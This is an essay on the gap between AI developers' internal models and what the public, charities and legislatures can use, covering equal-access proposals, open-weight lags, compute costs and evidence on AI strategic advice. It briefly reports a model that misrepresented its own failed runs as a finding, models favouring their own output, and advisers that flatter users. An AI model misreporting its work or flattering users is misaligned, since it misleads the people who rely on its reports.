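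### One rule for staff and the public

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, Kokotajlo guessed that developers usually announced a new ability three to nine months after it first appeared internally. He expected companies to stay quiet for longer once they had AGI, by which he meant AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. Meanwhile, they would use the system to build better ones. He expected a few dozen people to judge whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials to decide which of their warnings to act on. Stix and colleagues warned in the same month that internal deployment could let a company accumulate power undetected.

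Those few people would also have an adviser that nobody else had. Kokotajlo expects the company's lawyers to want help with lawsuits and its communications team to want it against critics. He writes that everyone with access would be asking for advice on "everything from grand strategy to petty office politics". He imagines leaders who fear being put on trial for reckless decisions asking the AI how to avoid prosecution.

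Kokotajlo used to think openness would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what American companies are doing even if the American public doesn't. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

But he doesn't propose equal access in his essay. He asks developers to publish their best internal benchmark results and a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the company is not endangering the public. He also asks them to give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to every model still in internal use, for safety research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from August 2026, likewise favours giving the government and the public more visibility into automated AI research. Disclosure of this kind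 would address much of the worry about secret acceleration, but it would do little about unequal advice, because a group such as a trade union can't use benchmark results to plan a campaign.

AI Futures Project moved closer to supporting equal access in mid-2026 with *Beware delaying public deployment*, which argues that people learn what a model can do mainly by using it, and that releasing it only to chosen partners misses most of the benefit. The note also objects to safety checks that delay only the public release. An AI that does a company's research helps shape the next model, so if it has goals its makers didn't intend, or serves only a few people, its successor may too, and testing the successor before release may come too late. The note advises against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It also suggests that once models can nearly automate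 AI research, developers should release each one before using it for their own research.

This reverses the usual order, which some existing laws reinforce. The note lists the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 among the rules that may delay a model's release while the developer's staff keep using it. Its author thinks such policies may do more harm than good, but is "far from confident".

### Applying the rule to Mythos Preview

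Under the equal-access rule, Anthropic would have had to put Mythos Preview on sale as soon as its staff began using it, or keep them from using it until it was ready for the public. Immediate release would have given the model to attackers before owners had fixed the flaws in their software. The company could have lost fifteen weeks of internal work by waiting.

A workable equal-access rule would have to exempt the staff who test a model and build its safeguards. It would also have to define testing narrowly, or a company could call ordinary use a test. The public would presumably get a version with filters against misuse, so access still wouldn't be quite equal.

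AI Futures Project takes the misuse objection seriously but thinks people overrate it. The author would tentatively have released Mythos soon after training, because models of that class do not seem to pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But an attack that shut a country's hospitals for a week would fall short of a global catastrophe, and Anthropic was trying to prevent attacks of roughly that kind. The argument is more persuasive about longer delays. The author accepts that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term, but thinks the effect is unclear over one to five years and probably harmful after that. If the public model suddenly jumps several generations, defenders will have had less practice than they would with steady releases.

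The author thinks the biggest drawback of public access is plausibly that it would speed up competitors' AI research. Filters on AI research could prevent some of this, and a ministry or charity that wanted advice on a draft law would lose little from them.

Limited computing power is a more practical obstacle. In the spring the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials apparently worried about misuse and about Anthropic lacking the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. A developer short of computing power could comply with an equal-access rule on paper but set a price or usage limit that kept nearly everyone out. The rule would therefore need to cover capacity and price as well as permission.

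An equal-access rule would also conflict with what Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* calls a de facto preapproval regime. During the limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule would have required OpenAI to keep the model from its own staff too. Some people might welcome that, since the safety restriction would then apply inside the company. But officials could also stop a developer's research by refusing to let the company sell the result.

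Some people concerned about safety want less public access. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, one commenter called ending public access a step towards an eventual pause in AI development, provided that safety organisations kept their access. The AI Futures note concedes that delaying release might slow development, and says that people counting on this should admit it, at least to themselves. If the pause never came, developers would have models that the public could not use.

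The *AI 2040 transparency plan* is the most detailed version of equal access. The AI Futures Project wrote it to accompany a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI development. Anyone could buy computing time inside the research data centres and get the same access as the company's researchers, including experimenting on half-trained models. A limit of about one megabyte per second on all data leaving the building would keep the trained parameters inside. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that two thirds of algorithmic secrets would still leak, but accepts this because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret rival projects. Neither this plan nor Kokotajlo's simpler rule has been put into practice.

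### From shared advice to shared action

Access alone isn't enough for people to know what to do about AI. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber argues that good advisers could help whole societies agree on what to do. His main concern is an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in AI progress that might follow once AI systems can design better AI systems.

Goldhaber starts from three conditions. People have AI advisers that they trust and consult. The advisers deserve this trust because they consistently use reliable methods for finding out what is true and avoid deceiving themselves. They also share enough of those methods for different advisers, and the people using them, to trust one another's reasoning. If these conditions hold and an intelligence explosion really is dangerous, he argues, the advisers will recommend avoiding it, and humanity can coordinate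 around that advice. He doesn't assume that wise advisers would favour a halt, and he says that building the answer into them beforehand would destroy the trust.

Goldhaber keeps the third condition separate from the second because real advisers will not be perfectly rational. He mentions Aumann's agreement theorem, which shows that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot go on disagreeing. For perfectly rational advisers, the third condition might therefore seem to follow from the second.

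He then sketches two ways this might work. In one, every citizen consults an adviser and learns that most people stand to lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Because citizens know that everyone else has a similar adviser, they can infer that their view is widely shared and become willing to act on it. In the other, governments consult advisers before making threats or deals. They understand the likely results of each move, are less likely to attack one another's AI systems by mistake, and get help designing ways to verify an agreement.

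The theorem is about beliefs, though, and parties that agree on every fact can still want different things. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race towards more powerful AI or stop. Each would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, and a country that races alone takes 30 points from the one that stops. Their advisers agree on the chance of catastrophe, and both governments believe them. The table shows a country's expected points from each outcome, under two assumptions about the danger.

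| Agreed chance of catastrophe | Both stop | Racing alone | Stopping alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% if one races, 15% if both do | 0 | +20 | −40 | −15 |
| 40% if one races, 45% if both do | 0 | −10 | −70 | −45 |

At the lower level of danger, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and lose 15 points even though they understand the situation perfectly. At the higher level, a country should stop if it expects the other to stop and race if it expects the other to race. Shared advice can then lead both to stop, because each government knows that the other has heard the same warning.

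So Goldhaber's argument works best for dangers so large that nobody would want to risk them alone. For smaller ones, the parties also need measures that make racing less attractive, such as inspections backed by penalties. His advisers could help design such measures, but governments would still have to agree to them, and each would prefer terms that favored it.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the AI Futures scenario, uses an episode set in 2031 to show the difficulty. A Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release, and the whole world can see the research. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critic objects that openness has only let them use force in a well-informed way, and that a proper agreement would have a procedure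 for settling disputes, as the World Trade Organization does, so that the stronger party doesn't simply get its way. One of the scenario's creators replied that openness without such a procedure would still be a significant improvement on the present. That may be true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Goldhaber's.

The same problem arises in disputes within a country. A ministry and a developer might agree that ninety days of testing would catch more faults than thirty, but disagree about whether catching the extra faults is worth the lost sales. If each had its own loyal adviser, that adviser would help it argue its side.

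Goldhaber raises six doubts of his own. Advisers may flatter their users and entrench their existing beliefs. Their advice may be too hard to check. Advisers may inherit their developers' biases, such as a bias against worrying about catastrophe. Many groups will claim their AI is truthful, and users may not be able to tell which claims are true. Relying on advisers may gradually take decisions away from people. And advisers with good judgement may take longer to build than systems that are merely more powerful.

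Flattery is especially damaging to his argument, because advisers that confirm each person's opinions would give people no shared view to act on. Even without flattery, if most advisers run on two or three companies' models, they may all make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like stronger evidence than it is.

### What a public-interest adviser would need

An adviser for legislators, charities or citizens needs an operator that answers to them. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) suggests three kinds of public provider: a "public option" that competes with commercial services, a national agency modelled on a health service, and library-like organisations where people can use a model themselves and get help with it. A national agency would probably answer to a minister, which would make it awkward for an opposition party or a charity suing the government. The library tradition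 suits these users better, since librarians generally don't ask why a reader wants a book. A parliament could run its own service through its research staff.

Civil society groups could also share an operator. Forethought proposes that a watchdog run an automated tracker of executive orders, agency directives and government purchases of AI, and file systematic freedom of information requests about how officials use AI. Forethought is unsure how much difference this work would make. Hundreds of small charities could use the same tracker and ask an adviser what a new directive means for them.

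The cost depends mostly on how many people the adviser serves. At Fable 5.2's price of \$40 per million output tokens, serving 10,000 legislative and charity staff who each used a million a month would cost \$4.8 million a year, not counting input tokens, staff or security. Serving ten million adults at the same rate would cost \$4.8 billion. A wealthy country could easily afford the smaller service, but the larger one would probably need a cheaper model or strict limits on use. Multi-year funding would make it harder for a government to punish the operator for helping its critics.

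Users also need to know that nobody else will read their questions. The usual protection is zero data retention, where the company running the model doesn't store questions or answers. Under the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, only models behind the frontier could run with full zero data retention, so citizens would have to choose between the strongest advice and the most private. A critic of the AI 2040 scenario adds that the plan has few ways to make governments keep even that limited promise. The scenario's creator replied that the plan would still work with much more private use. An operator that runs a model on its own servers relies less on such promises, but its users have to trust the operator.

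The operator should also publish the model's standing instructions and every change to them. Users could then check that nobody had told the adviser to favour a particular policy, a kind of tampering that Goldhaber thinks would destroy trust. Bias that comes from training wouldn't appear in the instructions, so outside auditors would have to test for it, for instance by asking the same question as a trade union and then as an employers' federation and comparing the answers. They could use their own questions, without reading anybody's conversations. Forethought wants tests of this sort for models that governments use, covering honesty, flattery and resistance to manipulation, and considers present methods insufficient.

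### Where the model would come from

A contract for a developer's newest public model would give the operator the best advice available outside the company, but it would also make the operator dependent on a company that its users might be trying to regulate. *AI Neutrality* (2026) warns that a dominant provider can cut off customers who become competitors, or slow their service, which is harder to notice. It proposes a legal duty of neutrality, which could protect critics as well as competitors. Such a duty wouldn't help against an order like the June export controls, which would have left a legislature relying on Fable 5 without its adviser for nearly three weeks.

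Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once an operator has a copy. The operator can keep every question on its own machines and train the model further on, say, a parliament's past debates. It would have to pay for the hardware and write its own safeguards, and the model would be some way behind the best commercial ones. The supply of new open-weight models is also uncertain. The AI 2040 scenario includes a ban on further advanced ones, though its creator says the plan could work without the ban.

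Supporters of publicly built models want public control of a model's development as well as the finished product. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) defines public AI as having a clear public purpose, accountability to the public, and openly accessible computing, data and models. An earlier white paper, *Public AI* (2024), objects to a handful of unaccountable companies controlling AI development and argues that public investment would expand access to better tools. A publicly built model would give an operator the most control over what went into training. It would also cost the most, and a government that paid for the model could try to influence it.

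Britain and Sweden were making early efforts towards national systems like ChatGPT in 2023, and some public models now exist. In September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, along with its weights, training data and code. Anyone can download it, and the telecoms company Swisscom offers it to business customers. On general language tests, the larger version's base model scored about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was more than a year old. OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-5 the month before Apertus came out. Singapore's programme builds on Qwen, which is cheaper and gives it a stronger starting point but less control over the original training.

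Legislatures have mostly bought commercial products. The US House of Representatives announced in September 2025 that it would give staff access to Microsoft's Copilot. This gives people who write laws an AI assistant, but Copilot is a general office tool, and they get the commercial models it runs on only after the developers choose to release them. A legislature could add what these products lack, including published instructions and an outside auditor, without waiting for a publicly built model.

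## How large the access gap is, and whether it is growing

A charity that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has a weaker adviser than a ministry that buys Claude Fable, and Anthropic's staff may already be using something stronger than either. Computing power also matters, because someone who can run ten thousand copies of a model gets far more work from it than someone who can run ten. Researchers regularly measure how far open-weight models are behind the closed models on public sale. The evidence on developers' staff's head start and on differences in computing power consists of only a few dated cases and some forecasts.

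### Developers' staff and the public

Measuring how far the public lags behind a developer's staff requires knowing when the staff began using a model and when outsiders could first buy one as good. Developers publicise releases but seldom announce when internal use began.

Mythos Preview is the clearest case. Anthropic's staff began using it fifteen weeks before Fable 5 went on sale to the public. Fable 5's underlying model modestly exceeded Mythos Preview on tests of autonomous work, according to Anthropic's system card for the newer model.

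That wait was shorter than the six months or so that OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house, but one model from each of two companies can't establish a trend. The wait was also near the bottom of the three-to-six-month range that Nardo expected in *Model access for third-parties*.

The same lag in days can mean a larger or smaller gap in ability. Nardo thinks the lags before Mythos Preview did little harm because outsiders spent only a few more weeks using a model that was slightly worse than the new one. But Anthropic judged Mythos Preview significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, then its best public model, and found that its gains were above the earlier trend.

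In the meantime, Anthropic put Opus 4.7 on sale on 16 April and Opus 4.8 some weeks later, but neither was as capable as the model its staff already had. Someone who followed only the company's product launches would have seen steady progress and no sign of a gap. Outsiders knew about the stronger model because Anthropic published a system card for it, its first for a model it wasn't putting on general sale.

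Rival companies can also narrow the gap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale on 23 April, 58 days after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. The two models may not have been equally good, and OpenAI's staff presumably had GPT-5.5 for some time before it went on sale, but outsiders could get a model of roughly that strength without waiting for Fable 5.

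METR could have measured the gap more directly, since it had access to the best internal models of four developers in February and March. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes what agents inside those companies could do, but it doesn't compare them with the models then on sale. The result of such a comparison would depend on which models counted as public. Mythos Preview was publicly documented from 7 April, so comparing Anthropic's internal models with its documented ones could have shown almost no gap that month, even though ordinary customers couldn't use Mythos Preview.

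The gap can also remain after a release. When Fable 5's new filters detected a restricted topic, Anthropic's apps passed the request to Opus 4.8 and told the user. For customers who connected their own software, Anthropic blocked the request by default. The public could therefore get a weaker model for biology or cybersecurity than the one Anthropic's staff had used in February.

Nardo expected the lag to lengthen from mid-2026, mainly because officials would be more involved in releases and governments move slowly. More capable models would also need more vetting. Faster testing and developers' need for revenue would tend to shorten the lag. Nardo saw perhaps a 10% chance that the Mythos generation would be the last on general sale, but thought developers would more likely than not keep superhuman AI researchers off the open market until they had built superintelligence. Fable 5.1 and 5.2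 have since gone on sale, so developers are still selling ordinary frontier models. No developer has a superhuman AI researcher yet, so the forecast about withholding them is untested.

### Closed models and open-weight ones

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the best closed model between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch calculated the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

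The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as "significantly better". Each score is uncertain, so Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score outright would lengthen the average lag to six months.

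For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier, in November 2025. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either score, so the models could count as level under the lenient rule, but Kimi would still be behind under the strict one.

Epoch thinks its estimate may still be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen, than on public ones, probably because their developers work harder to raise public scores. An operator choosing a model for a parliament should expect results on its own questions to be closer to the private scores. Epoch also has to leave out any closed model without enough public results, which can include a developer's best one.

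The lag has grown a little on this measure. Epoch's previous estimate, from October 2025, was a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. But that estimate was an average over almost three years, while the newer one covers five months, so a few slow months for open-weight developers could account for the change. The 90% confidence interval for the newer gap is 7 to 11 points, which includes the old figure.

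Open-weight models lag further behind on specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows them about seven months behind on a September test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

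AISI also tested hacking ability and found that the lag depended on the length of the task. GLM-5.2, published in June, matched Opus 4.6 (February) on narrow tasks but only Opus 4.5 (the previous November) on longer exercises, which puts it four to seven months behind. AISI had found earlier open-weight models to be six to ten months behind, so by its measure the gap had narrowed. CAISI, the American testing body, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still rated it significantly below the strongest closed American models.

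In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed public model had first matched the score of each major open-weight model released since 2024, using a benchmark index designed for comparisons over time. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag of the four, at 64 days, when its weights became public on 4 November.

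These release-day figures understate how far open-weight models lag, because the lag grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch's average covers every day, including this waiting time, so its estimate of four months and Raschka's of two or three differ less than they appear to.

Together, the measurements don't clearly show the gap growing or shrinking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a gap of five points on Epoch's index on 1 September, down from an average of eight earlier in the year. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but the scores are Epoch's. The gap varies more by test than by year. It is three or four months on broad indexes and up to seven months on tests of hacking or visual reasoning.

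A user's nationality or politics can add months to the wait for a strong model. Kimi is Chinese, and some legislatures would not want to run it however well it scored. The best American open-weight model in early December was Amazon's Ergo, published on 1 December at about the level Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. Fable 5 went on sale 105 days after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview, which brings the total gap to 280 days. A legislature that insisted on running an American model on its own servers would therefore have waited about nine months for a model in the class that Anthropic's staff had in February.

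The wait was shorter for hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. CAISI had published an assessment of GLM-5.3 by 17 September, less than seven months after Anthropic's staff first got access to Mythos Preview.

### The same model with more computing power

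In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. That is 880,000 hours of agent time, or roughly a hundred years for one agent running nonstop.

An outsider with the same model would have struggled to copy this. Assuming each agent wrote 50 tokens a second throughout, the output would have cost about \$6.3 million at the \$40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2. A small charity could not afford that, but a large ministry could for a question it cared about, though it might hit a rate limit first. For a developer, the cost is only that of the computing, plus whatever it could have earned by selling that computing to customers.

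How much this matters for advice depends on the task. If a draft rule leads to a lawsuit in 10% of runs in the scenario exercise that costs \$1,000 for 500 runs, the standard error of that estimate is about 1.3 percentage points. Spending \$100,000 on 50,000 runs would reduce it to about 0.13 points, but few ministers would change a rule because the chance of a lawsuit was 10% instead of 9%. More runs also wouldn't correct bias in the simulation, which is probably the larger source of error.

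Rare outcomes are a better reason to pay for more runs. Something that happens once in a thousand runs would probably be missing from a set of 500, while a set of 50,000 would contain about 50 examples to study. A developer with spare computing could plan for an unlikely court ruling or a rival's odd reaction that a ministry's cheaper exercise never produced. But a computer could check the mathematicians' finished proof, and neither developers nor ministries can check policy proposals that way. If ten thousand agents proposed amendments to a bill, someone would have a lot of amendments to read and assess.

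No measurement shows whether the access gap is growing. The price per token of output has fallen, and *Behold Mythos!* gives a price of \$50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 at its June launch. Total bills could still rise if the most useful methods need many more agents. Nardo thinks outside safety groups could keep up if developers charged them no markup, partly because philanthropists could buy computing capacity early or invest in assets that gain value as computing prices rise. Most trade unions and small countries don't have donors who could do this for them.

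### When the same lag matters more

A lag of three months can be a minor nuisance or a serious disadvantage, depending on how fast models are improving. Let $U(T)$ be the uplift from the best internal model at time $T$, meaning how many times more productive it makes its users. Outsiders whose models are $d$ months behind get $U(T-d)$. The insiders' relative advantage is then

$$\frac{U(T)}{U(T-d)} = e^{\bar{g}d}$$

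where $\bar{g}$ is the average growth rate of uplift over the last $d$ months. If uplift grows exponentially, $\bar{g}$ stays the same and so does the advantage. If growth itself speeds up, $\bar{g}$ rises, and the same lag gives insiders a larger advantage each year.

Mozilla's figures illustrate the constant case, using task length instead of uplift. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete with 50% success doubles every 5.5 months, and that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind. That lag is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long (2^0.8). When Opus 4.6 could manage tasks that take a person about twelve hours, open-weight models would have managed tasks of about seven hours. The ratio stays at 1.74 as long as both kinds of model improve at the same rate. But Mozilla also estimates that the open-weight figure is doubling faster,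 every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months, which is a good reason not to extend these trends very far.

Nardo uses a forecast from the AI Futures Project's model to illustrate accelerating growth. The table adds the advantage each lag would give a developer's staff. Nardo marked the outsiders' figures for June 2028 as uncertain.

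| Date | Staff's uplift | Outsiders' uplift, 3-month lag | Staff's advantage | Outsiders' uplift, 6-month lag | Staff's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 to 1 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 9 to 1 | 3.3 | 25 to 1 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 20 to 1 | 9 | 190 to 1 |

In this forecast, uplift doubles about every four weeks in the three months to February 2029 and about every three weeks in the next three months, by which time AI is superintelligent. At that faster pace, a ten-day lag would give staff the same 1.4 to 1 advantage that a three-month lag gives in June 2028. Publishing a model's weights a few months after release, or giving officials access a few weeks before release, would then be much less useful than it is now.

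These projections about software research require growth much faster than any seen so far. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress. Mythos 5 had beaten the long-run trend by about as much as Mythos Preview did, whereas compounding acceleration should have produced a larger jump. Anthropic was judging its own work, though METR's outside testing was consistent with its conclusion.

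Nardo expects the table to overstate the gap for outsiders because they mostly do work that gains less from AI than software does. Bottlenecks could shrink the gap much further. For example, AI might speed up only half of a policy team's work, with the other half spent on meetings, consultations and waiting for replies. In February 2029, an uplift of 84 on the first half would make the whole team 1.98 times as fast, while an uplift of 9 would make it 1.8 times as fast. The advantage would then be about 10% instead of ninefold. By May 2029 it would be about 1%, because both teams would spend nearly all their time on the half that AI can't speed up.

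If AI could speed up 90% of the work, the February advantage would be about 80%, so its size depends heavily on how much of the work still has to wait for people. The calculation covers only speed and leaves out any advantage from a stronger model giving better advice.

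## Whether a stronger model gives better strategic advice

No one has yet made a good direct measurement of how much better a newer model's strategic advice is than an older one's. Researchers have measured forecasting, where a few months' progress makes a small difference, and finished projects, where it can make a large one. In a few trials, people making decisions received AI advice, and some did worse with it.

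### Why advice is hard to score

Suppose one adviser tells a ministry to require ninety days of testing for new frontier models, and another recommends thirty. The ministry chooses ninety, and a developer postpones its next release. Nobody can observe what the developer would have done under the thirty-day rule, so nobody can say which adviser was right. Officials may also disagree about whether the postponement was a failure, since some of them may have wanted the delay.

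The results of strategic advice also take a long time to appear. If a rule takes a year to pass and another year to have visible effects, the model that recommended it will be obsolete before anyone can judge the advice.

Advisers are also hard to compare because a plan's success depends partly on luck. Suppose a stronger adviser's plans succeed 60% of the time and a weaker one's 50%, which would be a valuable difference. A study would need nearly 400 decisions with each adviser to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, and few ministries make 400 comparable decisions of any importance in a decade.

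### Forecasting

Forecasts are easier to score than strategic advice. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between its best human forecasters, called Pros, and bots that people build around general-purpose models. Its score for a yes-or-no question is $100 \ln(b/p)$, where $b$ is the probability that the bots gave to the actual outcome and $p$ is the probability that the Pros gave it.

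*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time by chance. The Pros had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. If the Pros gave a 60% probability to an event that then happened, bots trailing by 20 points on that question would have given it about 49%, and bots trailing by 0.26 points would have given it 59.8%.

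The best individual people still have an edge, since four of the ten Pros beat every bot over the summer. Combining the bots didn't close the gap, as a team of all 274 scored 12 points below the Pros.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, and one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Entrants also see the current market price on the market questions, and most score worse than they would by submitting that price as their forecast.

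Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI system anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even if the market is overreacting to the news. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the question. It also cites a "large margin" for the Pros on Metaculus, but this year's results have made that claim out of date. Its point about markets is still fair for policy advice, because there is rarely a market price to start from when a ministry asks about its own draft rule.

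In spring 2026, Metaculus produced some evidence on how much an outsider loses by using a slightly older model, which is a separate question from whether AI can match people. It gave 65 of its own bots the same instructions and varied mainly the model. The table shows how some of them scored against one another, with zero as the average. "High" means the model spent longer reasoning before answering.

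| Model | Released | Standard reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 8.5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 4.6 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6.5 | 8.6 |

At the standard setting, o3 did better than models up to eight months newer. Each score has a margin of error of roughly three or four points, so the order may be partly luck, but newer models clearly had no large advantage. Longer reasoning helped in all eight pairs that Metaculus compared. Outsiders can pay for longer reasoning, but not for a model that a developer hasn't released.

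Over a longer period, newer models do forecast better. Metaculus estimated that the best models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so a model four months older would score 3.6 points lower. If the newer model gave a 60% chance to something that happened, the older one would typically have given it about 58%. In autumn 2025, the software around the model, which searches for news and combines several forecasts, added 5 to 11 points to the best bots' scores. That software need not be expensive, since hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in the spring. A charity with a four-month-old model and a well-built forecasting system could therefore forecast better than a developer's employee who just typed the question into the newest model, although a developer could build such a system too.

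These forecasting contests test predictions of what will happen, usually within a few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A ministry deciding whether to require thirty or ninety days of testing needs to know what would happen under each rule, but it can score only the forecast for the rule it chooses. A model could be very good at predicting Tesla's deliveries and poor at comparing two rules, and adding more questions to the contests would not reveal this weakness.

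### Open-ended work

Strategic advice also involves deciding which questions matter, reading a lot of disorganized material and making proposals that people can act on. Only people can judge most of this. Epoch AI, which compiles the capabilities index, has tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, drafting short articles and designing graphics. The graders hold the output to the standard they expect of employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

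*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October round. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Even so, Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The models did better on well-defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. An adviser that made the same mistake in a scenario exercise might tell a ministry that developers would refuse to negotiate, when the simulation had just stopped early.

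The November round is the best evidence that benchmark scores are a poor guide to this kind of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model asked to compare its plan with an official's may favour its own even when the official's is better.

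There was also a mismatch in October, when GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index but tied with it on the real tasks.

Other tests of professional work don't agree on which model is best. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design. The benchmark, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, deliberately leaves out government work. Epoch's tasks are probably closer to what a policy team does, but they reflect one research organisation's tastes, and a handful of tasks can easily favour one model.

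A developer whose unreleased model leads on benchmarks may therefore get no better advice from it than a ministry gets from a rival's public model. The 17-point difference was between two models that anyone could buy. A policy team might gain more by trying both on its own past work and picking the better one than by getting either one a few weeks early.

The gap between model generations can be much larger on finished projects than on forecasts. Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data, publishes a test in which agents attempt real freelance projects and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's. Figures republished by Human Progress show that Claude Opus 4.6 produced acceptable work on 4.17% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and Fable 5 on 16.1%. The success rate nearly quadrupled between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, which were released about four months apart. Some of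 the improvement came from better software around the newer models.

One reason for the difference is that one bad part can make a whole project fail. Suppose a project has ten parts, each equally likely to be good enough, and the client accepts it only if all ten are. A model that succeeds on 73% of parts would complete about 4% of projects, while one that succeeds on 83% would complete about 16%. So a modest improvement on each part can look like a much larger one in the finished project.

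How much a lag harms a ministry then depends on how it uses the advice. If officials read a draft plan, fix the weak parts and discard the rest, the difference between 73% and 83% means some extra editing. If they hand a whole negotiation or consultation to an agent and expect to use the result unedited, the older model may be nearly useless. Officials mostly edit drafts today, which limits the harm of being a few months behind, but the harm will grow if they start to delegate more.

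METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 for eight hours on making a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A four-month lag in model access therefore slowed work on this task considerably, even with people in charge. But this was a pilot with one coding task, and anyone can check whether a script has improved by timing it. A policy team has no similar way to check whether its latest draft is better than the last one.

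### Trials with people making decisions

The trials closest to strategic advice used models that are now well out of date, but their results still show how people respond to advice that is sometimes wrong.

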